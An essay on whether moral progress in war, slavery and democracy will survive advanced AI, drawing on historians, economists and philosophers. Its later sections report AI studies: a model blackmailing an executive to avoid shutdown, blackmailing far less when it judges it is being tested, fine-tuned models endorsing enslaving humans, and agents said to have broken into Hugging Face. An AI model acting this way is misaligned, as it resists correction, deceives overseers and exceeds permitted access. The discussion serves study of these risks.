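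In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2018) asked whether the relative peace since the Second World War might be luck. He examined the 95 wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003 and killed at least 1,000 people in battle. A new one began every 1.91 years on average. Their death tolls varied enormously, reaching 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War.

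Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) builds on the work of the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, who thought that wars begin at random with the same probability every year, and that their sizes follow a power law. This means that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). For wars with more than about 7,000 deaths, the paper estimates α at 1.53. The chance that a war exceeds a given size then falls as x^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common. With such a distribution, many small wars can occur in a row by chance before an enormous one.

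To see what chance alone could produce, Clauset simulated thousands of alternative histories. He kept the start dates of the 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the list of real sizes, with repeats allowed. The causes of war never change in these histories. He then counted the large wars, meaning those in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

The real record contains 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Ten of them began between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were only five, or one every 12.8 years. This drop may not reflect a real improvement, because 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as quiet. About 11 per cent contained a period as violent as the years from 1914 to 1939.

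Clauset next extended the simulations beyond 2003 and assumed that real large wars would keep starting every 12.8 years. He asked when the real total would fall below the totals in 95 per cent of the simulations, the usual standard for ruling out chance. He found that this would happen between about 2103 and 2143. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, the date would have been only a few decades earlier.

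In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset compares the problem to flipping a coin. If a coin is biased to land heads only 40 per cent of the time, eight heads in 20 flips would be weak evidence of the bias, because a fair coin gives eight or fewer a quarter of the time. Forty heads in 100 flips would be much better evidence, because a fair coin gives 40 or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. Large wars are so rare that the historical record is a very small sample.

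The result therefore doesn't show that the danger of war is unchanged, because Clauset's test would probably not detect a halving of the true rate of large wars after 1945. He concludes that any change cannot have been dramatic. The 62 per cent figure also counts quiet periods anywhere in a simulated history. Pinker had reasons to pick out the years after 1945, which followed a catastrophic war, the first nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations. Chance would produce a quiet period in those particular years less often than somewhere in the whole history.

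### Braumoeller's criticism and Pinker's reply

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller objected to Pinker's use of deaths per person. According to Kordunsky, Braumoeller argued that population has grown so fast that almost anything a state does will decline over time when divided by population. Clauset adds that using such a rate means assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

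Braumoeller instead measured how often states threatened, displayed or used force, given their opportunities to do so. A small country such as Uruguay can realistically fight only a neighbour or two, and the break-up of empires created many such countries. After allowing for this, he found that states' willingness to fight had risen and fallen since 1816 but showed no overall trend. His book *Only the Dead* (2019) extended the analysis. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said he had hoped Pinker was right, but he had tested three meanings of "decline of war" and found a decline in only one, and only at the end of the Cold War. He also complained that Pinker had taken one graph from an unpublished paper containing six, and that it was the only one showing a decline in war.

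Pinker had answered an early version of this criticism by email in 2013. According to Kordunsky, he objected that counting every use of force treats "trivial shots across the bow" like wars that kill great numbers of people. He also pointed out that many states had cut conscription and military spending, which they would probably not have done if they were as ready to fight as ever. Pinker argues that a larger population also has more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same while the population doubles, something must have protected the additional people.

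Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate whether people's lives have improved from whether states treat each other better. If a feud kills one person a year in a village of 100, and still kills one a year after the village grows into a town of 10,000, each resident is much safer but the feuding families are no gentler. Pinker's figures support the claim that lives have improved, because a person's risk of dying in war fell after 1945. Braumoeller's count is a better test of how states treat each other, and it gives little reason to think that their behavior has improved.

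Other specialists accept part of Braumoeller's argument. A book note from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, finds him convincing on how often conflicts begin but calls his argument about the size of wars weak and confused. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepts that war did not become rarer during the Cold War. But he notes that, with the arguable exception of Russia and Ukraine, there had been no war between states since 2003, the longest such peace since before Napoleon. He hoped the forces that Pinker credits with promoting peace had merely been slow to work.

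Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began less than two years later. Uppsala University's conflict data programme (*UCDP*, 2026) counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, eight of them between states. Both figures are the highest since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of the 65 conflicts killed at least 1,000 people in battle. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the total at more than 255,000.

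Excluding massacres of civilians and fighting between groups such as drug cartels leaves about 153,600 deaths, or roughly 1.9 per 100,000 people worldwide. That is about six times Kordunsky's figure for 2013 and about a thirtieth of the figure for the early twentieth century. By Clauset's reasoning, a few terrible years cannot prove a trend towards war, just as some quiet decades could not prove a trend towards peace. Pinker denies ever predicting an end to large wars, though he did write that wars between developed states would not return any time soon.

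Even a real decline in war might owe more to fear than to morality. Many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war. Pinker doubts it, because conventional war had already become unbearably destructive and because countries without nuclear weapons have avoided war too. Canada and Spain, for example, did not fight over their fishing dispute. But if the destructiveness of conventional war restrained the great powers, they were still acting out of fear.

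### How a machine spread slavery

Slavery is a better test of moral progress than war, because abolition required powerful people to give up something valuable for the benefit of people who had no vote. The history of slavery in the United States also shows that better technology can worsen how people are treated.

Cotton that grows well in most of the American South has seeds that cling to the fibre, and cleaning a pound by hand took about a day. With the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, one person could clean about 50 pounds a day. The gin didn't speed up planting or picking, but planters could now sell as much cotton as their workers could pick, so each worker became more valuable to them. American output grew from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about four million in 1860.

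Over the same period, the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 0.7 million to about 4 million, or 2.5 per cent a year. Congress had banned the import of slaves from 1808, so births account for most of the increase. The cotton gin gave planters a reason to keep the children in slavery and pay high prices for them, though it didn't cause the births. Traders and planters moved roughly a million people from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west, often separating families for good.

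Slavery might have survived without the cotton gin, since planters also used slaves to grow tobacco, rice and sugar. Cotton did not require slavery either, because Indian peasants had grown it for centuries. The decisive factor was American law, which let owners keep workers whose labour had become more valuable. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this is the case where higher demand for their labour hurts workers who cannot leave.

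Slavery was not dying out on its own, either. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer estimated in 1958 that buying slaves had earned Southern planters about as much as other investments would have. Slavery ended in the United States because the South lost a war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

### Why Britain abolished slavery

In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more Africans into slavery than those of any other country. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid slave owners £20 million, about two-fifths of a year's government spending. The former slaves received nothing and had to keep working for their owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

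In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, attributed British abolition to economic interest. He argued that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the sugar colonies declined after American independence. Manufacturers who wanted free trade then had no reason to protect expensive West Indian sugar. Williams did not deny that the abolitionists were sincere, but he thought they succeeded because powerful interests no longer needed slavery.

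Seymour Drescher found in *Econocide* (1977) that in the years before 1807 the slave colonies accounted for at least as much of Britain's trade as they had before American independence, and that British planters were expanding into newly conquered territory. If Williams was right, the colonies should have been losing their value during this period. Drescher called abolition "econocide" because he thought Britain had killed a thriving business. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of its national income each year for about sixty years.

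Williams still has defenders. David Ryden argued in 2009 that planters were producing more sugar than they could sell in the years just before 1807, which made Parliament more willing to stop the supply of new slaves. The abolitionists also appealed to self-interest in 1806, when they won a ban on selling slaves to foreign colonies by presenting it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in the war with Napoleon. Self-interest may explain the timing of some votes, but it cannot easily explain why 519 petitions against the trade reached Parliament in 1792, many of them from people who had no stake in sugar.

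In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown tries to explain why Britons organised against slavery after many had disliked it for decades without acting. In his account, the American Revolution prompted the change because each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and a campaign against the slave trade offered Britain a way to recover its moral standing. Quakers already had the network to start such a campaign. Brown suggests that the movement might never have begun without the war and a few determined people.

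In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill draws from this the broader conclusion that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone otherwise. If it had, he thinks, slavery might still be common today. The Netherlands supports part of his argument. It was rich, commercial and fairly tolerant, but it never developed a mass movement against slavery and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Nazi Germany later used millions of forced labourers in its factories and farms, so industry had not made coercion unworkable.

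Independent movements elsewhere would count against MacAskill's view. Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, and Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade, but these were not independent, because reformers in these places read many of the same books and some belonged to the same religious networks. Nobody has found an earlier mass movement against slavery itself, although slave societies had existed for thousands of years.

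Enslaved people also fought slavery themselves. Those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, defeated French, Spanish and British armies, and founded Haiti in 1804. A revolt by tens of thousands of people in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 helped persuade Parliament that keeping slavery would be dangerous. Some of what looks like growing sympathy was a response to force, as it was with the English rioters of the same years.

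I think Drescher makes the stronger case about the role of economic interest, while Brown best explains why a campaign against slavery began when it did. MacAskill's claim that slavery might otherwise have lasted to the present is much harder to establish, because we can't test how two centuries of history would have gone differently.

### Does growth make people generous?

The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising incomes make societies more tolerant, fair and democratic. People judge their success against their own past and against other people. When most people live better than before, they worry less about others catching up, but when incomes stagnate, they can feel successful only by staying ahead of somebody else. Friedman therefore thinks growth matters more than wealth, so even a rich country may become meaner if it stops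 growing.

Friedman points out that Congress passed the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a boom, whereas southern states tightened segregation during the hard times of the late nineteenth century. There are counterexamples to his argument, both of growth without greater tolerance and of generosity in a slump. The cotton South grew rich while it defended slavery. China's economy has grown enormously since the late 1970s without its government becoming democratic. The New Deal, which expanded help for the poor, came during the Great Depression, and Friedman treats it as an exception.

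Recent years also fit Friedman's argument poorly. World income per person has risen considerably since 2003, while democracy for the average person has declined by 30 per cent on V-Dem's measure. Nord and colleagues also report that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Friedman can reply that the gains of growth have gone mostly to the rich, and that many Americans have therefore not felt them. That may be true, but then the distribution of income matters as much as growth.

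### Does reasoning widen sympathy?

The philosopher Peter Singer gives ideas a larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thinks evolution gave people sympathy for relatives and for those who might return a favour. But people who live together also have to justify what they do with reasons that others can accept, and "because it benefits me" won't convince anyone else. Once they admit that another person's suffering matters, the need to be consistent pushes them to ask why a foreigner's suffering, or an animal's, should matter less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may carry people further than they intended to go.

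Pinker makes a similar argument about the Enlightenment. He notes that Christianity accepted slavery for more than 1,500 years and says that agitation against it took off only with John Locke and later philosophers. Locke fits this account poorly in one respect, since he invested in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves. But other people could apply his arguments about liberty more consistently than he did, which is how Singer's escalator should work.

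If reasoning widens sympathy, educated societies should not turn to mass cruelty, yet Germany had some of the best universities in the world before 1933. Pinker replies that Germany also had a large subculture that hated Enlightenment ideas, and that this subculture murdered the one that held them. The reply is fair as history, but it means good arguments can lose to organised violence.

In *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, Braumoeller suspects Pinker of circular reasoning, because the Enlightenment produced many ideas and Pinker credits it only with the peaceful ones. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Braumoeller says that modern nationalism and the idea of fighting wars to bring peace came from the same period. Slave owners also used reasoning to justify slavery, and in the decades before the American Civil War they wrote long defences of it based on the Bible, history and what they took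 to be science.

Animals are an even harder case for Singer. His arguments on their behalf have persuaded many people, and many countries now have laws against cruelty. But people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens from intensive farms. Pinker answers "maybe, but maybe not" when asked whether people will one day regard eating meat as they now regard slavery. Reasoning has changed what people say about animals much more than what they eat. Argument can change behaviour too, as it did when hundreds of thousands of people gave up sugar during the British campaign against slavery, but that campaign also had organisers and petitioned Parliament.

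### Does security make people inclusive?

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people can be either inclusive or hostile towards outsiders, depending on their circumstances. Through most of human evolution, strangers could bring disease, violence or competition for food. People therefore evolved to become suspicious when they notice signs of such threats, and can be more open when the signs are absent. Good government, medicine and peaceful trade remove the threats, and moral progress can follow. That progress can reverse if the dangers return, or if a politician convinces people that they have.

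This explains better than Singer's theory why educated people may turn on a minority. It also fits Braumoeller's more hopeful finding, which he described to 80,000 Hours, that international orders (groups of states that share rules and institutions) predict peace better than general human progress does. In Reiter's summary, Braumoeller holds that such an order reduces conflict among its members but may increase their conflict with outsiders. Western Europe, for instance, has been peaceful since 1945, while several of its states have fought elsewhere.

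Several inclusive reforms came in dangerous times, which counts against Buchanan and Powell's theory. Britain banned the slave trade while it was at war with Napoleon. France abolished slavery in 1794 with enemies on its borders, then restored it in 1802, when it was more secure. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, three years after the deadliest war in history. Women in several countries won the vote during or just after the First World War.

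Buchanan and Powell could answer that security makes reform easier without being strictly necessary, or that people respond to perceived threats rather than real ones. There is evidence that fear makes people more hostile to outsiders. But if any failure of tolerance can be taken as a sign that people felt threatened, no evidence could refute the theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure fear before attitudes change rather than infer it from the change.

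None of the three causes is enough by itself. The Dutch were wealthy but had no abolition campaign, and revolutionary France had the right ideas but reversed its abolition within eight years. Britain had money to buy off the slave owners, a widely read argument against slavery, and institutions that let ordinary people press it. Even so, abolition came more than forty years after the organised campaign began, and rebellions in the colonies probably hastened it.

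### Who is judging?

People today judge the past by values inherited from the winners of past struggles. If the Confederacy had won the American Civil War and flourished, its schools might now teach that history had progressed towards a proper racial order. The winners' approval of an outcome is therefore weak evidence that it was good.

Random change would look like progress too. Suppose a society answers many moral questions with yes or no, and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of reversing at random in every generation. People would then agree with the previous generation on 90 per cent of the questions, with the society of five generations ago on about 66 per cent, and with that of ten generations ago on about 55 per cent. Judging by their own answers, they would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to the truth. Every later generation would see the same thing, even if it had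 reversed many of today's answers.

The best reply appeals to the judgement of people who lived under the old arrangements. Parents in every age tried to save their children. European surgeons relied on bloodletting for almost two thousand years, and patients endured this painful and harmful treatment because they were desperate to get well. Enslaved people risked their lives to escape and rebel, and freed people did not ask to return to their owners. They did not need modern values to know that slavery was bad for them. In the random model, by contrast, only people who happen to hold the later answers have a reason to prefer them.

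This reply cannot settle whether everything people now call progress is progress. Many medieval Christians would have regarded the decline of religious faith as a catastrophe, and no rebellion or escape shows that they were wrong. It also cannot account for peoples who disappeared. Life expectancy in the Americas is far higher than in 1491, but that average includes no descendants of communities that conquest and disease wiped out.

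## Would that progress continue alongside capable machines?

People who agree that abolishing slavery was progress can disagree about whether such progress will continue once machines do most of the work. Some expect it to continue because it has gone on for a long time. Others ask what caused it and whether those causes will last. A third group expects reasoning to lead any sufficiently intelligent mind, human or not, towards similar moral views.

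### Is two hundred years long enough?

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, points out in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years and that democracy has been common for only about 200. Trends of that length often reverse. Greek democracy faded after a few centuries, and witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and vanished within about two. Even Egyptian mummification, which lasted three thousand years, eventually ended. Garfinkel estimates about a four in five chance that democracy will be substantially less common in a thousand years.

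A rule of thumb from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott gives nearly the same figure. If democracy's rise has lasted 200 years and will last another 1,000, people today are living in the first sixth of that period. The chance of that is one in six, unless they have reason to think they live at a special time.

The result of this reasoning depends on which trend one picks. Murder in western Europe has been falling for perhaps 600 years, and the same rule gives that decline a three-in-eight chance of lasting another thousand. The rule also leaves out why a trend began, which matters a great deal if machines are about to change the conditions that produced it.

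### Values that pay

The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that a society's values depend on how it gets its energy. Societies whose values suit their way of life conquer their neighbours, outlast them, or get copied by them. Foragers can't carry much wealth, and anyone who dislikes a would-be chief can walk away. Farming ties people to the land and rewards coordination, so farming societies that taught obedience did better. Industrial societies do better if they use everyone's talents and have a large class of educated workers and customers.

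The table draws on a book summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and on a long online review, also titled *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day, in kilocalories | About 5,000 | Up to 30,000 | About 230,000 (the West in the 1970s) |
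| Political hierarchy | They resist it | They accept it | They reject it in principle |
| Wealth inequality (Gini) | Low (0.25) | High (0.48) | Some (0.25–0.35 seems most sustainable) |
| Male dominance | Moderate | Strong | They increasingly reject it |
| Deaths from violence | About 10% | About 5% | About 0.7% |

Morris concludes that today's most cherished values may stop being useful fairly soon, because the way people get energy is changing again. Automation would make this more likely. Suppose an open society, which uses everyone's talents, gets 100 units of output from its people, while a rigid hierarchy gets 60. The open society is two-thirds richer. If machines add 10,000 units to each, the open society's lead shrinks to 0.4 per cent. If respecting everyone's rights takes 1 per cent of its output, it falls behind.

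Four critics replied to Morris in the same book. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens was a farming society with democratic values, and that Morris treats modern capitalism's ideals of competition and efficiency as laws of history. The historian Jonathan Spence complained that Morris's scheme conveys nothing of what life was like in any of these societies. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies and that the only question is how much a problem requires. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, calls that answer flippant and sides with Seaford and Spence.

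The novelist Margaret Atwood asked about horse-riding herders, whom Morris leaves out. Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that warrior herders became the ruling class in much of Eurasia, so many farming societies had two sets of values, one for warriors and one for farmers. Ranalli also thinks social organisation explains values better than energy does. Athens and Venice lived by trade, which rewards initiative, and they developed fairly modern values without coal or oil. If he is right, a country could switch from oil to solar power and keep its values as long as people's initiative still mattered, but automation could change those values even if energy use stayed the same.

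The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised the most fundamental objection, that the values a society holds may differ from the values it ought to hold. If she is right, a society could be perfectly adapted to its machines and still be unjust. Morris rejects the distinction. In his view, the values of a machine age would be the ones that work in it, and nobody could justifiably call them worse.

The evidence is also weaker for industry than for farming. Farming began independently in several places, and kings and hierarchies followed on different continents, which is hard to explain without something like Morris's theory. Industry began only once and spread from Europe along with European power, so nobody can tell how far industry itself made people value equality.

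People who agree that material conditions change values can still disagree about how machines will change them. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), observes that national values differ in two main ways, one of which is closely related to national wealth. He thinks rich people drift back towards the values of foragers because they no longer need the discipline of farm life. If values do follow wealth, a rich society with machines might become more tolerant than any today, provided that most people shared the riches. Morris argues instead that values follow usefulness, in which case the same society might lose its reason to treat people as equals. Wealth and the usefulness of ordinary people have risen together since 1800, so it is impossible to tell from the record which of them changed values. Automation could, for the first time, increase wealth while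 making ordinary people less useful.

### What elites have to lose

Garfinkel's own explanation builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters will do. In a farming country the rich own land, which a government can easily divide among the poor. A car factory is much harder to divide without ruining it, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrial elites also gain from some of what voters want, such as schools that train their workers.

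Full automation would reverse much of this. Most people might live on welfare payments and a few on investments, so the poor would have strong reason to demand more and the rich would gain nothing by agreeing. Strikes and protests would also lose their force. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation in which democracy can grow. His argument is a version of the premise that institutions serve the people they need, and he warns against trusting such theories very much.

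The theory explains why elites accept democracy better than how they would remove it. In an established democracy, they would have to cancel elections, and soldiers, judges and voters may still object if machines have not yet replaced them. Later writers expect pressure on democracy to begin before full automation. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, also argues that democracy rests on unusual conditions that may not last, and that it is already in decline. The political scientist Carles Boix adds that automation may bring factories back to rich countries. Poorer countries could then lose the industry that might have made them stable democracies, while their governments gain better tools for surveillance.

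### Would intelligent minds agree about morality?

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, have a more hopeful theory. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that very different cultures have moved in a liberal direction because people have gradually discovered moral truths. If he is right, minds much better at reasoning than ours might discover more of them.

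*Contra Huemer On Morals* answers with an example from fashion. Rich people wore ornate clothes until factories made them cheap, and then plain clothes became the mark of good taste, though nobody had discovered the correct way to dress. Many societies can change in the same direction because they are all getting richer, whether or not there is a truth to find.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), raises a different difficulty. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It would reason about people to predict what they will do, but understanding their suffering better would give it no reason to spare them.

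The thesis could hold even if moral realism is true. The paperclip maker could know that killing people is wrong and not care, just as a person may admit a duty to give to charity and still keep the money. Some realists deny this, because they think that anyone who really believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat reluctant to do it. Even if they are right, an agent that cares about paperclips could avoid learning ethics if it expected that knowledge to interfere with its work. The weakest part of the case for convergence is therefore the step from knowing what is right to wanting to do it.

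Bostrom's claim also concerns only which minds are possible, not how likely developers are to build a paperclip maker, and developers do not choose goals at random.

### Better Futures

William MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) is about how people might improve the long-run future as well as prevent extinction. In one of the essays, *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people with power would come to agree on what is good and act on it, even with superintelligent advisers.

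People agree today about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any aim. With enough technology, different aims would require different things. Someone who values only pleasure might want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, which would horrify someone who thinks people should get what they want. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so differences in their views have had little chance to grow. AI would let people reflect for much longer, start from different assumptions and choose advisers who share them, which could move their views further apart.

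Forethought does not take past progress as proof that it will continue, either. Liberal values may have spread through a single accident of history, because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners are under pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. None of these explanations implies that progress will continue once human labour has lost its economic value.

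Wealth may not make people generous enough to compensate for this. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their fortunes and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that amount.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who disagree. If most people wanted a comfortable version of ordinary life and a few wanted to create as many happy beings as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at between 5 and 10 per cent of what it could be, up from below 1 per cent. But trade helps only those who have something to offer, so people without property or power would again depend on the goodwill of others.

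The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds the central argument "surprisingly robust" but too speculative about how the future will go. The percentages are especially open to that criticism because they depend on a scale of value that few people share. People who care about the long-run future also disagree about whose future it should be. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want humanity to last with others who think a great future needs very different values, and perhaps different beings.

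### From people to machines

The people who benefited from earlier reforms usually helped win them by escaping, rebelling, striking or writing about their lives. Forethought warns that machines may not be able to do this, because developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude. Developers could also build systems that plead for freedom without feeling anything. Because training shapes what a machine says about itself, those statements are poor evidence of what it feels.

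Many people are already open to the idea of machine minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69 per cent wanted to ban sentient AI, so people can care about such beings and still not want anyone to create them.

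Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The median researcher put the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 at 25 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at 30 per cent. More people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment. Factory farming continues even though animal welfare is popular, so people who favour protecting AI in a survey may not give up anything to do it.

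Some American states have acted in the other direction. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, and both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, running companies or marrying. These measures are partly meant to stop companies from claiming that an AI, as a separate person, is responsible for the harm it did. Legal personhood does not depend on having feelings, since corporations have it, so a legislature can refuse it to AI without judging whether AI suffers. Ohio's bill would make that judgement, although whether AI is sentient is a question of fact that legislators cannot settle by voting.

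The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving AI systems the rights to hold property and make contracts would protect people as well, because the systems would then have something to lose from conflict. That argument does not depend on whether the systems feel anything.

Anthropic has taken the most visible steps among developers. In August 2025 it gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, thinks such efforts are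 misguided. He argued in August 2025 that there is no evidence of conscious AI and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people will campaign for the rights of software while neglecting one another.

Anthropic's model welfare measures cost it very little. They are a sensible precaution if nobody knows whether models have experiences, but they do not show how a company would treat a model whose welfare conflicted with its profits. Cotton planters faced such a conflict, and most of them found reasons to disregard the welfare of the people they enslaved.

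### From machines to people

Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, a language model is trained on text that contains much of what people have written about right and wrong, including the arguments against slavery. Developers then train it to behave in a particular way, sometimes using written principles. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest and to care about people, and hopes that it may eventually help people see moral questions better.

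The text used to train models also contains defences of slavery, instructions for fraud and stories about machines that kill their makers. A model trained only on what people had written by 1800 would have learnt far more excuses for slavery than arguments against it. Today's models may likewise learn mistakes that people still share, and running millions of copies of those models could make the mistakes harder to correct.

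Training seems to give models something like a moral character, but a fragile one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws and no mention of ethics. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers about a fifth of the time to a set of unrelated questions the researchers had selected, and sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans. The model did not behave this way when the training examples made clear that the flawed code was for a computer security class. It had apparently learnt to act like the sort of assistant that would secretly sabotage its users, even in tasks unrelated to code. By the same mechanism, training on good behaviour might also improve a model's behaviour in situations its examples don't cover.

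Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere placed 16 models in invented companies. In one test, the model learnt that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. In a variant where the model had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Newer models may do better in such tests, but they may also be better at recognising them.

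Researchers can show that models know human moral ideas, usually act on them, and can stop doing so under pressure or after a little more training. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had also learnt from human writing. Nobody can yet test whether a system would keep treating people well once it no longer needed them and they could no longer correct it, because no existing system is in that position.

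### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks trying to keep machines submissive is a mistake, because systems much more intelligent than people will find ways around any control. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving them something like maternal instincts instead. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts into a machine.

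Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, disagreed at the same conference and said AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton, was more sympathetic. He compared the proposal to his own idea of building machines that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed limits that include empathy and submission to humans.

Machines also lack the evolutionary history behind a mother's care. Mothers who neglected their children left fewer descendants, so evolution favoured care. Even so, mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns when food or help was short, as the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy documented in *Mother Nature* (1999). An AI gains no descendants by caring for people unless people decide which systems to copy, and Lo and Zhao's model shows how easily the link between caring and being copied can weaken.

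Li's objection would remain even if the instinct could be built and made permanent. Good parents raise children to manage without them, but people would never catch up with these mothers and would always depend on them. Being loved would make that dependence much better, but most adults would still resent having someone else make their important decisions throughout their lives.

### Is there enough time?

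Major reforms have usually taken decades. The British campaign against slavery took 46 years to succeed. American women held their first convention for equal rights in 1848 and won the vote nationwide in 1920. Opinion can move faster. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015, the year the Supreme Court made such marriages legal in every state. But in this case, many supporters had come to know gay relatives and friends, and the change took little away from anyone else.

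Persuading people to care about machines would be harder if it meant giving up cheap labour, and they would have more to give up as the campaign went on. If the number of AI copies doubled every two years, a twenty-year campaign would end with about a thousand times as many copies as it began with, and the economy would rely on them far more. AI generations are also far shorter than human ones, so the systems a reform was meant to protect might be gone by the time it passed.

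AI could also speed up moral change by finding evidence and testing arguments much faster than people can. People would still have to want the answers. Some political delays are also useful because they give those who would lose from a change time to object. A society that revised its morals every year on the advice of machines might be unable to tell when the advice was bad.

When people want protections for themselves, the order of events may matter more than the speed. The British campaigners could take 46 years because the people they were trying to persuade still held power in 1833. Workers who want a secure share of what machines produce, or voters who want to limit what machines are allowed to decide, have to win those protections while employers and governments still depend on these people.
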